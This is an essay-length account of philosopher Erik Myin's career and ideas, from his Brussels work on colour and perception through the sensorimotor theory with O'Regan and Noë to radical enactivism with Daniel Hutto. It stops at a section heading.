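# Erik Myin's career and his route to radical enactivism

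## Background and the early work in Brussels, 1988–2001

Erik Myin is a philosopher of mind at the University of Antwerp, in Belgium. He is best known for two books he wrote with the philosopher Daniel Hutto, in which they argue that the simplest minds contain no descriptions of the world. His textbook *Of a Different Mind* followed in 2026. Before Antwerp he worked in Brussels, and some of the ideas in the later books go back to papers he wrote there.

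Myin headed the University of Antwerp's Centre for Philosophical Psychology from 1 October 2004 to 31 December 2019 and has been a member of it since, according to *Erik Myin*, his entry in the Belgian researcher database researchportal.be. The university's *Philosophy* staff list gave his rank as full professor in March 2026. According to the university's short description, the Centre studies how far a naturalistic explanation of mental life can go. None of these pages lists a degree, a university or a thesis for Myin, and neither does the author note at 49th Shelf's *Erik Myin*.

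### The picture he argues against

Much of Myin's writing argues against the information-processing view of the mind, which has been standard in cognitive science for decades. On this view, seeing and thinking are kinds of computing. When you catch a ball, for example, your eyes take in a pattern of light, and your brain works out from it where the ball is and how fast it is travelling, calculates where it will come down, and sends instructions to your arm. One of the research projects Myin supervises at the University of Antwerp is explicitly opposed to this computationalist view, according to which neural activity simply is information processing.

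For that story to work, something in your head has to stand for the ball. Philosophers call it a mental representation, a state inside an agent that guides thought or action by standing for something. A representation has content, which is the way it presents the world as being, for example that the ball is four metres off and falling. Content can be true or false, accurate or inaccurate. If the ball is six metres off, the representation is wrong and you will probably miss it. Content differs from mere cause and effect because it can be wrong, whereas a footprint has a cause but can't be wrong about it.

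The catcher also experiences the red of the ball against the sky and the smack of it in the palm. This experience, called phenomenal consciousness, raises a separate puzzle, because it seems possible to describe the computing in full without explaining why any of it feels like something.

Enactivism is a family of views that explain minds by what living agents do in their surroundings, not by inner models of those surroundings. An enactivist would say, for example, that a fielder can catch a high ball without predicting where it will land. She watches the ball and runs so that it keeps climbing in her view at a steady rate. She backs away if the climb speeds up, because the ball is going over her head, and comes forward if it slows down, because the ball is going to drop short. On this account, her skill lies in the loop between moving and seeing, and explaining it doesn't require a model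 of the flight path. A defender of representations can reply that something in her must still register the ball's climb, and that this registering is itself a small representation. This is a good reply, and a fair amount of the later dispute is about whether it works.

Enactivists differ over how much the view should include. The main claim in the Antwerp project on ethics and enactivism, which Myin co-supervises, is that brain, body and environment form one coupled system and play equal parts in shaping experience. A broader version appears in *sensorimotor subjectivity* (2012), a text on the philosopher Evan Thompson's website. It describes the mind as involving three kinds of bodily activity at once: the self-regulation that keeps an organism alive and makes it alert or hungry, the coupling of sensing with movement, and dealings with other people. It also ties cognitive science closely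 to phenomenology, the philosophical study of lived experience. Myin's early work is nearly all about the coupling of sensing with movement, which he came to through vision, art and colour.

### Reviews and a one-page commentary

Myin's earliest known publications are book reviews in the Belgian journal *Philosophica*. The first listed on PhilPeople, an online directory of philosophers, is a 1988 review of Hilary Putnam's *Representation and Reality*. Putnam had been among the first philosophers to compare mental states with the states of a computing machine, but in this book he rejected that idea, arguing that a computational state cannot by itself determine what a thought is about. In 1990 Myin reviewed *The Artificial Intelligence Debate*, a collection edited by Stephen Graubard in which researchers and critics argued over programs based on explicit symbols and rules and over neural networks,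 which were then coming back into favour. In 1991 he reviewed Thomas Nagel's *The View from Nowhere*, on the clash between a person's own standpoint and the detached standpoint of science.

The reviews on that list concern subjects that Myin returned to in his later work: content, the computer model of mind, and experience. But journals assign books for many reasons, and the PhilPeople entries give only the reviews' titles, so they are evidence of what Myin was reading but not of what he thought of it.

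In 1998 Myin put forward a thesis of his own in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, a journal that prints long articles together with short replies from other researchers. His one-page reply, "Trading in form for content and taking the sting out of the mind-body problem", deals with an idea called analytical isomorphism. Luiz Pessoa, Evan Thompson and Alva Noë had attacked the idea in an article on perceptual completion published in the journal that year, and Myin was very probably answering that article.

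Each eye has a blind spot, a patch at the back with no receptors, yet nobody sees a hole in the scene. Someone who accepts analytical isomorphism reasons that, since the experience has no gap, a gapless pattern of activity somewhere in the brain must match it. Philosophers call the physical state that carries a content its vehicle, so this reasoning infers the form of the vehicle from the form of the content. Myin saw this as one instance of a general demand that the relation between vehicle and content be transparent, meaning roughly that anyone who inspected the vehicle closely enough could see why it has its content. He placed that demand at the centre of the mind-body problem and held that one can give it up.

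The comparison with ink helps here too, since the word "red" means red even when it is printed in black. If brain states are like that, it is no problem that we find nothing red or gapless in the neurons. A philosopher struck by the gulf between neurons and experience will object that the missing transparency is the mind-body problem, and that dropping the demand for it means ignoring that problem. Myin claimed that one can drop the demand without begging the question against such a philosopher, which is a lot to establish in a page. In 1998 he was loosening the tie between vehicle and content, but he had not yet given up either notion.

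### Two sciences of seeing

The earliest firm evidence of Myin in Brussels is a cognitive science conference on perception, consciousness and art, held from 17 to 19 May 1999 at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, the city's Dutch-speaking university. A later call for papers, *Art, Brain and Consciousness*, by Myin and his co-editor Joseph Goguen, a computer scientist in San Diego, records the conference's date and programme. It gives Myin's address as the university's Centre for Logic and Philosophy of Science. The deadline for submissions was May 2003, so he evidently still had a place there well after 2001.

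Papers from the meeting came out in the August/September 2000 number of the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*, the second of two on art and the brain. Goguen had edited the earlier one alone. Its main article, a neurological theory of aesthetic experience by V. S. Ramachandran and William Hirstein, had started an argument between contributors who wanted a neurobiology of art and those who thought that body, culture and surroundings mattered at least as much. The Brussels papers were similarly mixed, with a preliminary brain-scanning study by Robert Solso next to Amy Ione on Cézanne, Rafael De Clercq on why aesthetic experience is hard to put into words, and C. L. Hardin on how colours look.

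In his introductory paper, *Two sciences of perception and visual art*, Myin (2000) divided vision science into a representational and a nonrepresentational kind. Representational scientists hold that to see is to create an internal replica of the external world, while nonrepresentational scientists hold that seeing is a process of active engagement with the environment. Myin then asked what each kind could contribute to understanding how artists make art and how people appreciate it, which led him to discuss visual consciousness as well.

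The replica view appeals to common sense because the eye does form an image. However, O'Regan and Noë (2001) argue in *A sensorimotor account of vision and visual consciousness* that although the visual areas of the brain contain maps of the scene, activity in a map does not explain why anyone has the experience of seeing. Something extra seems necessary, and they mention proposals such as a "commentary" system towards the front of the brain. Proponents of the engagement view don't have to explain how an inner picture becomes conscious, because on their view there isn't one. They do have to explain what kind of engagement amounts to seeing, and why dreams and hallucinations can be so vivid when there is nothing to engage with.

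The two views of seeing would probably lead to different accounts of painting. If seeing is building a replica, a realistic picture works by producing in the viewer the same replica that the real scene would have produced, and the painter is a practical expert on the brain. On the view that seeing is engagement, looking at a picture is a different activity from looking at the scene, and the painter is exploring how looking works. Myin returned to the subject in a 2008 paper on Velázquez's *Las Meninas*, with the phrase "the illusion of illusionism" in its title. Illusionism here is the view that convincing pictures give viewers the illusion of seeing their subjects face to face.

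One other paper in the 2000 issue is very close to the engagement side. In *Experience and Experiment in Art*, Noë (2000) treated experience as interactive engagement with the environment and argued that some art, including the sculpture of Richard Serra and Tony Smith, gives people a way to reflect on their own perceiving. Noë and Myin were soon to write together, but this paper almost certainly did not come out of the Brussels meeting. The contents list published by Imprint Academic places it straight after Hardin's without a break, but the fuller list that Goguen and Myin gave ends the Brussels papers with Hardin's and puts Noë's under a separate heading for further papers and reviews. Noë's abstract doesn't mention Brussels either. The lists don't show whether he attended.

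### Could colours be swapped?

Myin weighed two approaches in the introduction, and he took a side in two papers on colour from 2001. Colour looks like the hardest subject for an enactivist, because it is easy to believe that distance or shape has to do with moving around, while red just seems to be there.

The inverted spectrum is the traditional argument for treating colour as private and inner. In the version that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inverted Qualia* entry traces to John Locke, ripe tomatoes give one person the experiences that grass gives everyone else, and vice versa. (Philosophers call the felt qualities of experience "qualia".) This person has still learned to call tomatoes "red" and stops at the same traffic lights as everyone else. If such a case is possible, then what people do and say does not determine how things feel to them, and a theory of perception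 as activity leaves out that feeling entirely.

Myin (2001), in *Color and the duplication assumption*, approached this through the work of the philosopher Susan Hurley. The paper appeared in an issue of the journal *Synthese* for which Myin also wrote the two-page editorial introduction. It is listed among articles by Hurley, by Noë, and by O'Regan and Noë in dblp's *Synthese, Volume 129* contents list. Hurley (2001), in *Perception and Action*, identified two assumptions in the traditional view of perception and action: that causes run only from perceiving to acting, and that each is only a means to the other, as when someone turns their head to get a better look. She wanted to give up both, arguing that behaviourists had given up only the second and ecological psychologists only the first.

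That view is incompatible with what Hurley called the Duplication Assumption. This is the assumption that a creature and its exact inner duplicate could function exactly alike even if the duplicate lived in a systematically distorted world, such as a mirror image of ours. If they could, what is inside a creature would be enough to fix its mind, whatever its surroundings. Hurley objected that perception and action depend on each other from moment to moment. Roughly, the duplicate's movements change what it senses, which changes its next movements, so the two creatures' inner states will not stay matched unless the distortion also extends to the duplicate's limbs. In that case, it is hard to maintain that only their surroundings differ.

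Hurley thought this worked for space but not for colour. Turning your head shifts where the tomato is in view but never turns it green, so a colour-reversed world seems easy to set up. Myin disagreed. He began with lightness, the scale from black to white, and claimed that duplication makes even less sense there than in some of the spatial cases. He based this partly on movement and partly on a basic physical asymmetry between black and white.

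Ordinary optics makes this plausible, whatever examples one picks. White surfaces reflect most of the light that reaches them and black ones absorb it, so a white wall brightens a room and a black wall does not. Someone leaning over a page darkens it with their shadow, but cannot cast a patch of brightness in the same way. If black and white surfaces were swapped everywhere, these relations would not swap with them. A lens in front of the duplicate's eye could not undo the change either, because it would have to add light where none arrives. Myin then extended his case from lightness to hue, which is the harder step. The physical difference between reflecting long wavelengths and reflecting middle wavelengths is much less lopsided than the difference between reflecting light and absorbing it, so a defender of inversion would do best to contest this step.

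In *Constrained inversions of sensations* (2001), Myin argued against a more careful version of the inverted spectrum argument. Critics such as Daniel Dennett had complained that the argument relies on a notion of qualia so loose that it rules nothing out. In response, some philosophers rebuilt it without qualia and allowed only physical changes. They could change the world by replacing the colour of every surface with its complement, or change the person by crossing the nerve cables that run from the senses to more central parts of the brain. The best-known example is Ned Block's "Inverted Earth", a planet where the sky is yellow and visitors unknowingly wear colour-inverting lenses. Myin cited it in the *Synthese* paper.

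Myin answered the idea of changing the world by repeating that the physical properties lack the symmetry that a clean swap requires. He answered the idea of crossing the cables with experimental evidence, and concluded that such rewiring is either impossible or would not invert what the subject senses. Experiments on ferrets published in 2000, which he may or may not have had in mind, illustrate how a brain area can fail to keep its old kind of sensation after rewiring. Researchers had redirected nerve fibres from the eyes of newborn ferrets into the part of the brain that normally handles hearing, and the grown animals responded to lights as things seen. If the kind of experience depended only on which brain area was active, they should have responded as if to sounds.

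Sundström (2002), in *An Argument Against Spectrum Inversion*, reported that doubters of spectrum inversion had recently often appealed to asymmetries between colours as people perceive them. They reasoned that two people's colour experiences could differ in quality without anyone noticing only if the experiences shared the same structure, so an asymmetrical structure would make a swap detectable. Myin's asymmetries, at least those between black and white, are in the physical world, which makes them harder to dismiss as a quirk of human eyes.

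Believers in inversion usually reply that a thought experiment only has to be conceivable, so physical obstacles do not matter. This reply has some force for the old inverted spectrum, but it is much weaker for the constrained versions, whose whole appeal was that they replaced loose talk of qualia with changes that could be described physically. Anyone who relies on those versions has to care whether the changes would work.

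Myin also drew a larger, less secure conclusion. He proposed that the constrained arguments fail for a deeper reason, which is that a sensation doesn't belong to the brain alone, because the perceiver's body and surroundings are part of it too. The *Synthese* paper contains a milder version of this idea, a call for a broader conception of the vehicle of colour perception. Yet someone could accept everything he wrote about shadows and nerve cables and still locate the feel of red in a brain that reorganises itself when its inputs change. The failure of the swaps is consistent with Myin's proposal but does not establish it, although it removes one of the main reasons for thinking that the proposal must be false.

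PhilArchive, an online archive of philosophy papers, lists 72 citations of Myin's *Synthese* paper, including Alex Byrne and David Hilbert's much-discussed defence of colour realism and a 2003 paper by Hurley and Noë on the brain's plasticity. It lists none for *Constrained inversions*, where he made the bolder claim. *Constrained inversions* cited O'Regan and Noë's new account of vision, and in the same year Myin co-wrote a paper with them.

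## The sensorimotor theory with Kevin O'Regan and the move to Antwerp

Kevin O'Regan studied theoretical physics in England and moved to Paris in 1975 to work in experimental psychology at the CNRS, the French national research organisation. He wrote his doctorate on eye movements in reading and later helped discover change blindness, the failure to notice large changes in a scene when something masks the moment of change. Alva Noë trained as a philosopher at Oxford and Harvard and was at the University of California, Santa Cruz, when he and O'Regan published *A sensorimotor account of vision and visual consciousness* in 2001.

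Myin began working with O'Regan and Noë at about the same time. The three wrote *Towards an Analytic phenomenology* for the proceedings of a colloquium held in Rome on 8 and 9 June 2001. The book came out only in 2004, and they evidently kept revising the paper, since it cites work from 2002 and 2003. It lists only the Vrije Universiteit Brussel as Myin's address. *Sensory consciousness explained (better) in terms of 'corporality' and 'alerting capacity'* (O'Regan, Myin and Noë, 2005) lists two addresses for him, the Centre for Philosophical Psychology in Antwerp and his old centre in Brussels, with an email account at each. He had become head of the Antwerp centre in October 2004, so he seems to have belonged to both universities for a while.

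### Laws, skill and the difference between the senses

O'Regan and Noë ask readers to imagine engineers steering an underwater vessel around the wreck of the Titanic when a sea monster scrambles the cables. The lights and dials still flicker, but nobody knows which belong to a camera and which to a robot arm. The engineers can find out by pressing buttons and watching what changes. On this view, the brain is in a similar position. Nothing about a nerve impulse from the eye marks it as visual, but impulses from the eye and the ear change in different ways when the body moves. O'Regan and Noë call these regularities sensorimotor contingencies, following the physicist Donald MacKay.

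Some of the regularities come from the sense organ and others from the object. The clearest example of the second kind is a straight line. If you run your eye along it, the receptors on the line's image stay on it, so the signal doesn't change. This would hold even if the retina were corrugated or the optic nerve scrambled. A brain could therefore detect straightness from what happens when the eye moves, without containing anything straight.

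The contrast between seeing and hearing comes mostly from the sense organs. O'Regan, Myin and Noë (2005) set it out roughly as follows in *Skill, corporality and alerting capacity in an account of sensory consciousness*, a companion chapter to the journal paper.

| Movement | Effect on seeing | Effect on hearing |
|---|---|---|
| Blinking | Large change | None |
| Moving the eyes | The image slides across the retina | None |
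| Turning the head | Some shift in the image | The two ears differ in timing and loudness |
| Moving forward | The image expands | The sound grows louder in both ears |

Perceiving also requires the ability to use these laws. O'Regan and Noë compare a working missile guidance system with a broken one. Both receive pictures from the camera, but only the working system adjusts properly when a left turn shifts the target to the right. Human mastery of the laws is also practical. Hardly anyone could describe how a curved surface distorts as the eye moves over it, but people notice at once when new glasses make the distortions unusual. The perceiver must also be exercising this skill at the time, and to be aware of what she sees, she must be using it in thought and planning. A driver deep in conversation may follow a red car without trouble and not be aware that it is red.

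On this theory, seeing feels different from hearing because the two are different activities, much as riding a horse differs from riding a motorcycle. O'Regan, Myin and Noë reject the usual explanation that the difference lies in which part of the brain is active. They argue that neural activity is only a code, and that looking for the feel of red in it is like looking for a word's meaning in the shapes of its letters.

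They have a better argument about touch. On their account, to feel that a sponge is soft is to know in practice that it will give when you press it. One can imagine any brain process that accompanies softness accompanying hardness instead, but it seems impossible to imagine pressing the sponge, finding that it yields, and feeling it as hard. This is convincing for softness, perhaps because yielding to pressure is most of what "soft" means, but less convincing for colour. The skill they propose for red includes knowing how the light from a red sheet of paper changes as you tilt it towards the window or the lamp. A believer in the inverted spectrum will say that she can imagine all of those changes going with the look of green. Myin had tried to block this objection in his 2001 papers on colour.

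### The reply to Andy Clark

An account of why seeing feels different from hearing may not explain why either feels like anything. Andy Clark, a philosopher of cognitive science, had suggested an answer based on what he called access to modality. Roughly, he proposed that a creature will have phenomenal feel if it can tell, without having to work it out, that it is seeing a difference rather than hearing it.

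In *Perceptual consciousness, access to modality and skill theories*, Myin and O'Regan (2002) agreed that skill could account for feel but found Clark's version too narrow. They held that skill gives a perceiver access to perceptual properties in general, so the feel of softness or of red comes from the skills for dealing with soft or red things as well as from knowing which sense is being used.

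They also wanted to "dereify" experience, that is, to stop treating it as a single inner thing that the brain must produce. They divided it into four features, which Evan Thompson quotes in *Sensorimotor subjectivity and the enactive approach to experience* (2005). An experience seems to be going on in me, like the humming of a motor. It forces itself on me without any effort of mine. I can't fully put it into words, and it is mine. Myin and O'Regan used bodiliness and grabbiness to explain the first two features, and explained the third by pointing out that practical skills are generally hard to describe.

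### Bodiliness and grabbiness

As Bishop and Martin point out in *Contemporary Sensorimotor Theory*, O'Regan and Noë had already stressed both ideas in their reply to the commentaries on their 2001 article. The papers with Myin developed them. Antwerp's repository lists the 2005 journal paper as *Phenomenal consciousness explained (better) in terms of bodiliness and grabbiness*, but the printed version uses the terms "corporality" and "alerting capacity" instead.

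Bodiliness is the extent to which activity in a nerve channel depends systematically on body movements. Grabbiness is the extent to which input can trigger automatic orienting and divert the creature's thoughts. A signal that only triggers a reflex, such as a posture adjustment, has no grabbiness because it doesn't interrupt the creature's thoughts.

Suppose you are looking at a red wall. If you blink, the signal from your eyes drops sharply. If you glance aside, the light from the wall falls towards the edge of the retina, where the mix of receptors is different and the yellow pigment that covers the centre is missing, so the signal changes although the wall has not. If a piece of plaster falls off in the corner of your view, your eyes jump to it before you decide to look. Seeing the wall therefore has both properties to a high degree.

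When you remember the wall that night, rolling over or shutting your eyes does not change the memory. If you have forgotten that there was a light switch by the door, nothing alerts you to the loss, and you discover it only when you try to recall the switch. O'Regan, Myin and Noë make the same point with a grandmother whose glasses vanish, either from her face while you are looking at her or from your memory of her. Memories don't change as you move your body, and changes in them don't draw your attention. They take this to be why remembering has no sensory feel. Sensations, they write, cling to us "like a faithful dog", and they also draw our attention. They even suggest that having these two properties is what people mean when they say that a mental state has feel. That is a bold claim about meaning, and a philosopher who believes in qualia will deny that she means this.

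Since both properties come in degrees, feel should too. Driving a Porsche has a feel, but less of one than seeing red, because only a few movements, such as pressing the accelerator, affect how the car behaves. Being rich has even less, because you can withdraw money from the bank, but nothing alerts you when the bank loses it. The sense of where one's limbs are changes with every movement but seldom grabs attention, and the authors say it has no sensory quality. Pain is extremely grabby, but a headache changes only a little with anything you do, and they suggest that this may be why it seems to be inside you and hard to locate.

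The 2005 chapter contains a chart of mental states along these two dimensions. O'Regan and colleagues insist that both can be measured, for instance with an oscilloscope or a voltmeter, but they placed the states on the chart by judgement. The sense of balance shows how much this matters. In the Rome paper they gave it some grabbiness, because a violent tilt can make people dizzy, and accordingly a limited feel. In the chapter they gave it no grabbiness and no felt quality, which anyone who has been seasick may doubt. The rating of the feel changed along with the rating of grabbiness, which was supposed to predict it, and that is a poor sign for the prediction.

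The authors ask whether any of this explains what sensations are like or only describes it, and they answer with a comparison to life. Biologists once looked for a vital essence that caused growth and metabolism, but gave up the search when they came to see being alive as consisting in such activities. The authors think the search for an essence behind feel will end the same way. On their view, a conscious sensation is a sensorimotor skill that the person can also use in judgement and decision, and science can study both the skill and its use. In the Rome paper they apply this view to robots. A robot with bodily, grabby senses and mastery of the sensorimotor laws would still not feel, but it would if it could also use that mastery in its thinking, planning and speech. The comparison with life has an obvious weakness. Explaining growth, metabolism and reproduction leaves nothing for a vital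 essence to explain, but many philosophers think that explaining sensorimotor skills and their use would still leave feel unexplained.

Dreams are a harder test, since a dreamer's eyes are shut and her movements change nothing. O'Regan and colleagues reply that what counts is implicit reliance on the laws, whether or not they hold at the moment. If someone whisked the Porsche away while the driver had briefly closed his eyes and let go of the wheel, they suggest, he would still feel for a moment that he was driving it. A dreamer likewise "supposes", incorrectly, that more detail would appear if she looked, and in sleep she doesn't notice that nothing confirms this. An advantage of this account is that the brain would not have to construct the whole scene. But a supposition that can be incorrect looks a lot like a state with content, and defenders of a theory that replaces inner models with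 skill should be wary of it. Hutto (2005), in *Knowing what?*, complained in the same volume of the journal that O'Regan and Noë's theory slips easily into conservative thinking despite its emphasis on skill.

### Seeing with the skin, and other evidence

If the laws of vision make an experience visual, a person should be able to see through the skin when input from the skin obeys those laws. Sensory substitution devices come close to testing this. The neuroscientist Paul Bach-y-Rita built the first in the 1960s, connecting a video camera to a grid of vibrators that pressed a coarse version of the picture onto a blind person's skin.

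In the earliest trials the camera stood still in front of the objects, and the blind subjects mostly failed to identify them. Once they could move the camera themselves, they succeeded and began to locate the objects in front of them rather than on the skin. Trained users could easily switch from a grid on the back to one on the forehead. One version had 400 vibrators in two blocks, one on each side of the spine, but users noticed no gap in the scene. Once, someone moved the camera's zoom control without warning while a trained subject was wearing the vibrators on his back. The subject threw up his arms and jerked his head backwards, away from an object that seemed to be rushing at him from the front.

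These results are good evidence that control over the camera matters, and the zoom incident suggests that users were doing something quicker than calculating from touch. It is less clear whether they were seeing. Bach-y-Rita kept the word in quotation marks, partly because trained users felt no emotion at pictures of people they loved. O'Regan and Noë answered that emotional responses may depend on the senses through which someone first formed the attachment, and that poor resolution and missing colour make the device a limited kind of vision. The 2005 chapter adds the case of a blind woman, Pat Fletcher, who used a device that turns images into sound and described herself as seeing through it. Her testimony is striking, but a person may also say "see" because the device tells her what sighted people learn by looking. The authors admit that nobody had yet systematically analysed which sensorimotor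 laws such devices reproduce, so their prediction remains largely untested.

Myin pursued the subject in Antwerp, where the university lists a project of his on the philosophical implications of sensory substitution and another on sensory substitution, colour and space. A third, "Senses as tools", is about Molyneux's question of whether a blind person who knows cubes and spheres by touch could tell them apart by sight as soon as they could see. Myin proposed to approach it by combining sensorimotor theory with Clark's idea that people absorb external tools so thoroughly that the tools become parts of them.

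Change blindness provides a different kind of support. A sudden change in a scene normally draws the eye. If vision depends on this grabbiness, and not on a complete inner picture, people should miss changes whenever something masks the signal. Experimenters inserted a blank screen between two versions of a picture, or splashed a few blobs over it at the moment of the change. Viewers missed alterations of up to a fifth of the picture's area. They also tended to miss a change from red to blue that took about ten seconds. The experiments show that people retain less of a scene than they think, or at least compare less of it. They don't rule out inner pictures, because a viewer could have a detailed picture of each version and fail to compare the two.

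The authors treat Matthew Botvinick and Jonathan Cohen's rubber-arm experiment as stronger evidence than it is. The subject's own arm is hidden behind a screen while a rubber arm is in view, and the experimenter strokes both with brushes at the same time. After about ten minutes, the subject feels the touch on the rubber arm. This shows that sight can change where touch is felt, but it is little evidence about movement because the subject sits still throughout. The authors predicted a stronger effect if the subject's own actions were involved and noted that nobody had tested this.

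Experiments on colour test the theory more directly. In the mid-twentieth century Ivo Kohler had people wear goggles tinted, for instance, yellow on one side and blue on the other, so that an object's colour depended on where they turned their eyes. After some days they reported that colours looked normal again. Critics disputed this, but O'Regan and his colleagues found the same kind of adaptation with newer half-tinted spectacles. In the 2005 journal paper O'Regan and colleagues also describe a patch on a screen that is red when looked at directly and turns green as soon as the eye moves away. They predict that observers will eventually see the two as the same colour, and report "some degree of success" in testing this and related predictions. If this result held up, it would be the best support for the claim about colour, since the light at the centre of the eye would be the same as before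 and only the sensorimotor law would have changed.

### Thompson's missing subject

Thompson accepted much of this. He agreed that patterns of movement and sensation are a better explanation than brain areas of why seeing differs from hearing. But like Susan Hurley and Noë in 2003, he distinguished that question from the question of why there is any experience at all. Hurley and Noë had claimed to answer only the first question, while Myin, O'Regan and Noë claimed to answer both. Thompson argued that the account by Myin, O'Regan and Noë left out the subject who has the experience.

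Thompson first objected that knowledge needs a knower, and that the missile's guidance system knows nothing about tracking aeroplanes. He contrasted it with a bacterium that tumbles about until it happens to face a richer supply of sugar and then swims that way. The bacterium also has a loop between sensing and moving, but its loop serves to keep it alive, and sugar counts as food only because of what the bacterium needs. Thompson calls a system that produces and maintains itself in this way autonomous, and he thinks only such a system has a point of view. This also counts against the robot of the Rome paper, which could meet every condition in that paper without maintaining itself.

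Thompson's second, deeper complaint was that Myin and O'Regan's account leaves out what phenomenologists call pre-reflective self-consciousness. When you grasp a bottle, you feel the bottle as something other than you and the grasping as yours, without having to inspect the feeling and identify its owner. Myin and O'Regan had explained the subjectivity of experience by saying that a person who is conscious of something devotes all her capacities to it, which makes it "for her". Thompson replied that this explains how the bottle becomes available to her, but not how her experience of the bottle is present to her as her own. He added that the other features already contain the missing element, since Myin and O'Regan had defined an ongoing experience as one that seems to be happening "to me".

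The objection is strong because it uses their own definitions, and neither of the 2005 papers answers it. The chapter does briefly explain subjectivity, saying that experiences belong to the person who has them because she is the one who could act and exercise the skills. This explains why nobody else can have her experience, much as nobody else can take her walk, but Thompson was asking about something she feels. O'Regan later made a sense of self part of what a robot would need to feel, which partly meets Thompson's demand. But a self that a robot could have is unlikely to be the living, self-maintaining one Thompson meant.

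### From perception to the mind-body problem

Myin and O'Regan continued to write together, with a chapter on situated perception in a 2009 handbook and another on psychopathology in 2015. Inez Myin-Germeys, who studies psychosis in daily life, was the third author of the 2015 chapter, "From a Sensorimotor Account of Perception to an Interactive Approach to Psychopathology". The three reasoned that if experience is a way of interacting with one's surroundings, disturbed experience should be too. A researcher who wants to understand someone's growing suspicion of other people therefore has reason to look at how that person deals with others from day to day, as well as at the person's brain. The brain still matters because, on the sensorimotor view, it enables the interaction.

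In "Perception as Something We Do" (2016), which he wrote alone, Myin applied the same idea to the mind-body problem. If perceiving is a bodily activity, experience is not something further that physical events produce, so there are not two things to connect. He also wanted to explain why there seem to be two. One way to put his explanation is that going through an activity differs from describing it from outside. Reading a complete description of swimming is not the same as swimming, but nobody concludes from this that swimming contains a non-physical ingredient. Those who find consciousness mysterious will answer that we can see why the movements described amount to swimming, but not why those in a description of looking at a red wall should amount to an experience of red.

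Myin also returned to the problem of people who have experiences without moving, which the 2005 papers had handled with implicit suppositions. He now held that someone who lies still and sees, or seems to see, is still doing something, and that her past dealings with the world themselves shape what she does, not a representation of them. This account avoids the awkward claim that a dreamer supposes something false. A critic will say that the past can act now only through the traces it has left in the body, and will ask why those traces are not representations. To answer, Myin needs a principled difference between a trace that only changes how a creature responds and one that has content.

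## The books with Daniel Hutto and radical enactivism

Daniel Hutto criticized Myin's work before the two wrote together. In 2005, Hutto called the sensorimotor theory too conservative. He worried that it relied on practical know-how without explaining it in a way that ruled out inner representations.

The earliest known exchange between them came a year later in *Radical Enactivism* (2006), a collection on Hutto's philosophy edited by Richard Menary. Myin and Lars De Nul contributed a comment, "Feelings and objects", on what Hutto called the object-based schema, the habit of thinking of experiences as objects inside a person. If a headache is a thing in your head, like a stone in a shoe, it is natural to ask how brain cells could produce it and how anybody else could know that you have it. In *Consciousness and conceptual schema*, Hutto held that some central problems about consciousness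 change or disappear once we see that experience doesn't fit this schema.

Myin and De Nul doubted that the schema had any precise link with these problems. They suggested that the source might be a more general "objectivism", presumably the assumption that whatever is real can be described from no particular point of view. Someone could think of a headache as an activity rather than an object and still be puzzled about how it fits into such a description. Hutto (2006), in *Impossible problems and careful expositions*, replied that the problems have no solution, and that the schema is their source because it tempts people to think a straightforward solution is possible. The disagreement was fairly narrow, since Myin and O'Regan had already argued against treating experience as an inner thing, and both sides blamed the puzzle on a way of thinking.

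### From consciousness to content

The joint book began as one about consciousness. A University of Antwerp project called "Consciousness Clarified" was meant to develop a new position on how the mental relates to the physical, one that would also help scientists relate experience to objective data. By the time of another project, the book had a contract with MIT Press and the title "Enactivism Explicated. Consciousness Clarified", and was about a "radically noncognitivist" approach to awareness. A further grant, from the Research Foundation – Flanders, paid for finishing the manuscript under the title *Radicalizing Enactivism*. The university gives no dates for these projects, but the titles suggest this order. The last chapter of the published book is about consciousness, and most of the rest is about content.

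The preface to Hutto and Myin's *Radicalizing Enactivism* (2013) gives ordinary examples, such as finding your way through unfamiliar terrain, following someone's gaze or watching the sun rise. Hutto and Myin propose that such activities don't depend on processing contents and don't themselves represent how the world might be. They say that anyone who thinks otherwise credits basic minds with features that belong only to the minds built on top of them through culture.

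### The Hard Problem of Content

Hutto and Myin call their view Radical Enactive (or Embodied) Cognition, or REC. They reject the claim that cognition always involves content. Like many of their opponents, they hold that an explanation of the mind may use only what natural science can account for, and they ask where content could come from under that rule.

The usual answer starts from information. Scientists have a clear and objective notion of information as lawful covariance, meaning that two things reliably vary together. Froese (2014), in *Radicalizing Enactivism*, a review of the book, explains the notion with tree rings. The number of rings varies with the age of the tree, so the rings carry information about its age. A forester who knows how the two are related can work out the age, but without such a person there is only the covariance. If a tree grows two rings in one unusual year,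 the forester will get its age wrong, but the tree has made no mistake.

Covariance exists in nature whether or not anyone notices it, but it is neither true nor false. A defender of content can either stay with covariance, which science accepts but which isn't content, or appeal to information that already has content. If she does the latter, she has to explain how nature produces such information, which is the Hard Problem of Content. Hutto and Myin conclude that nature contains no contentful information for a brain to pick up and assemble into representations.

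Fred Dretske and Ruth Millikan had tried to solve the problem by appealing to evolution. If part of a frog's visual system evolved to respond to flies, it is malfunctioning when it responds to a pellet, and this seems to be a first step towards explaining error. Hutto and Myin accept that biological functions exist but deny that they are enough for content. In their second book they borrow an argument from Jerry Fodor. A frog that snaps at flies will survive whether its visual state means "fly" or "small, moving black dot", as long as most of the dots near it are flies. Natural selection depends on how many flies the frog eats, not on what its visual state means, so it can't determine which meaning is correct.

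Hutto and Myin conclude from Fodor's argument, which is often taken as a problem for one theory of content, that the frog is aiming at the fly without describing it in any way. They keep the evolutionary account, remove the content, and call the result teleosemiotics. They hold that evolution and an animal's own past have shaped it to respond in certain ways to certain things, and that its mind consists of these interactions, to which brain, body and surroundings contribute equally. In support, they cite Rodney Brooks's robots, one of which avoids obstacles without storing a map of its surroundings.

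The argument works better as a challenge than as a proof. If nobody has managed to explain content in natural terms, that is a good reason to see how much one can explain without content, but it doesn't show that nobody ever will manage.

REC keeps O'Regan and Noë's idea that perceiving is a skilled activity. But Hutto and Myin object that defenders of the sensorimotor theory tend to describe perceivers, or their brains, as making assumptions, predictions and judgements. An assumption can be wrong, so it has content. Froese agrees with the objection, which also applies to some of Myin's own earlier papers. In the 2005 papers, for example, the dreamer makes a mistaken supposition. In a 2014 chapter on vision, Myin and Jan Degenaar replaced this supposition with attunement. On their account, what a dreamer experiences depends almost entirely on her past interactions with the world.

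Noë (2021), in *The enactive approach*, answered that the knowledge in his theory was always practical and never a matter of believing propositions, but he insisted that it is knowledge. On his account, an animal experiences the hidden side of a tomato as present because it knows that moving would bring that side into view, not merely because moving would do so. Hutto and Myin want to explain this experience through a history of interaction, without any knowledge of that kind.

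### How content arises

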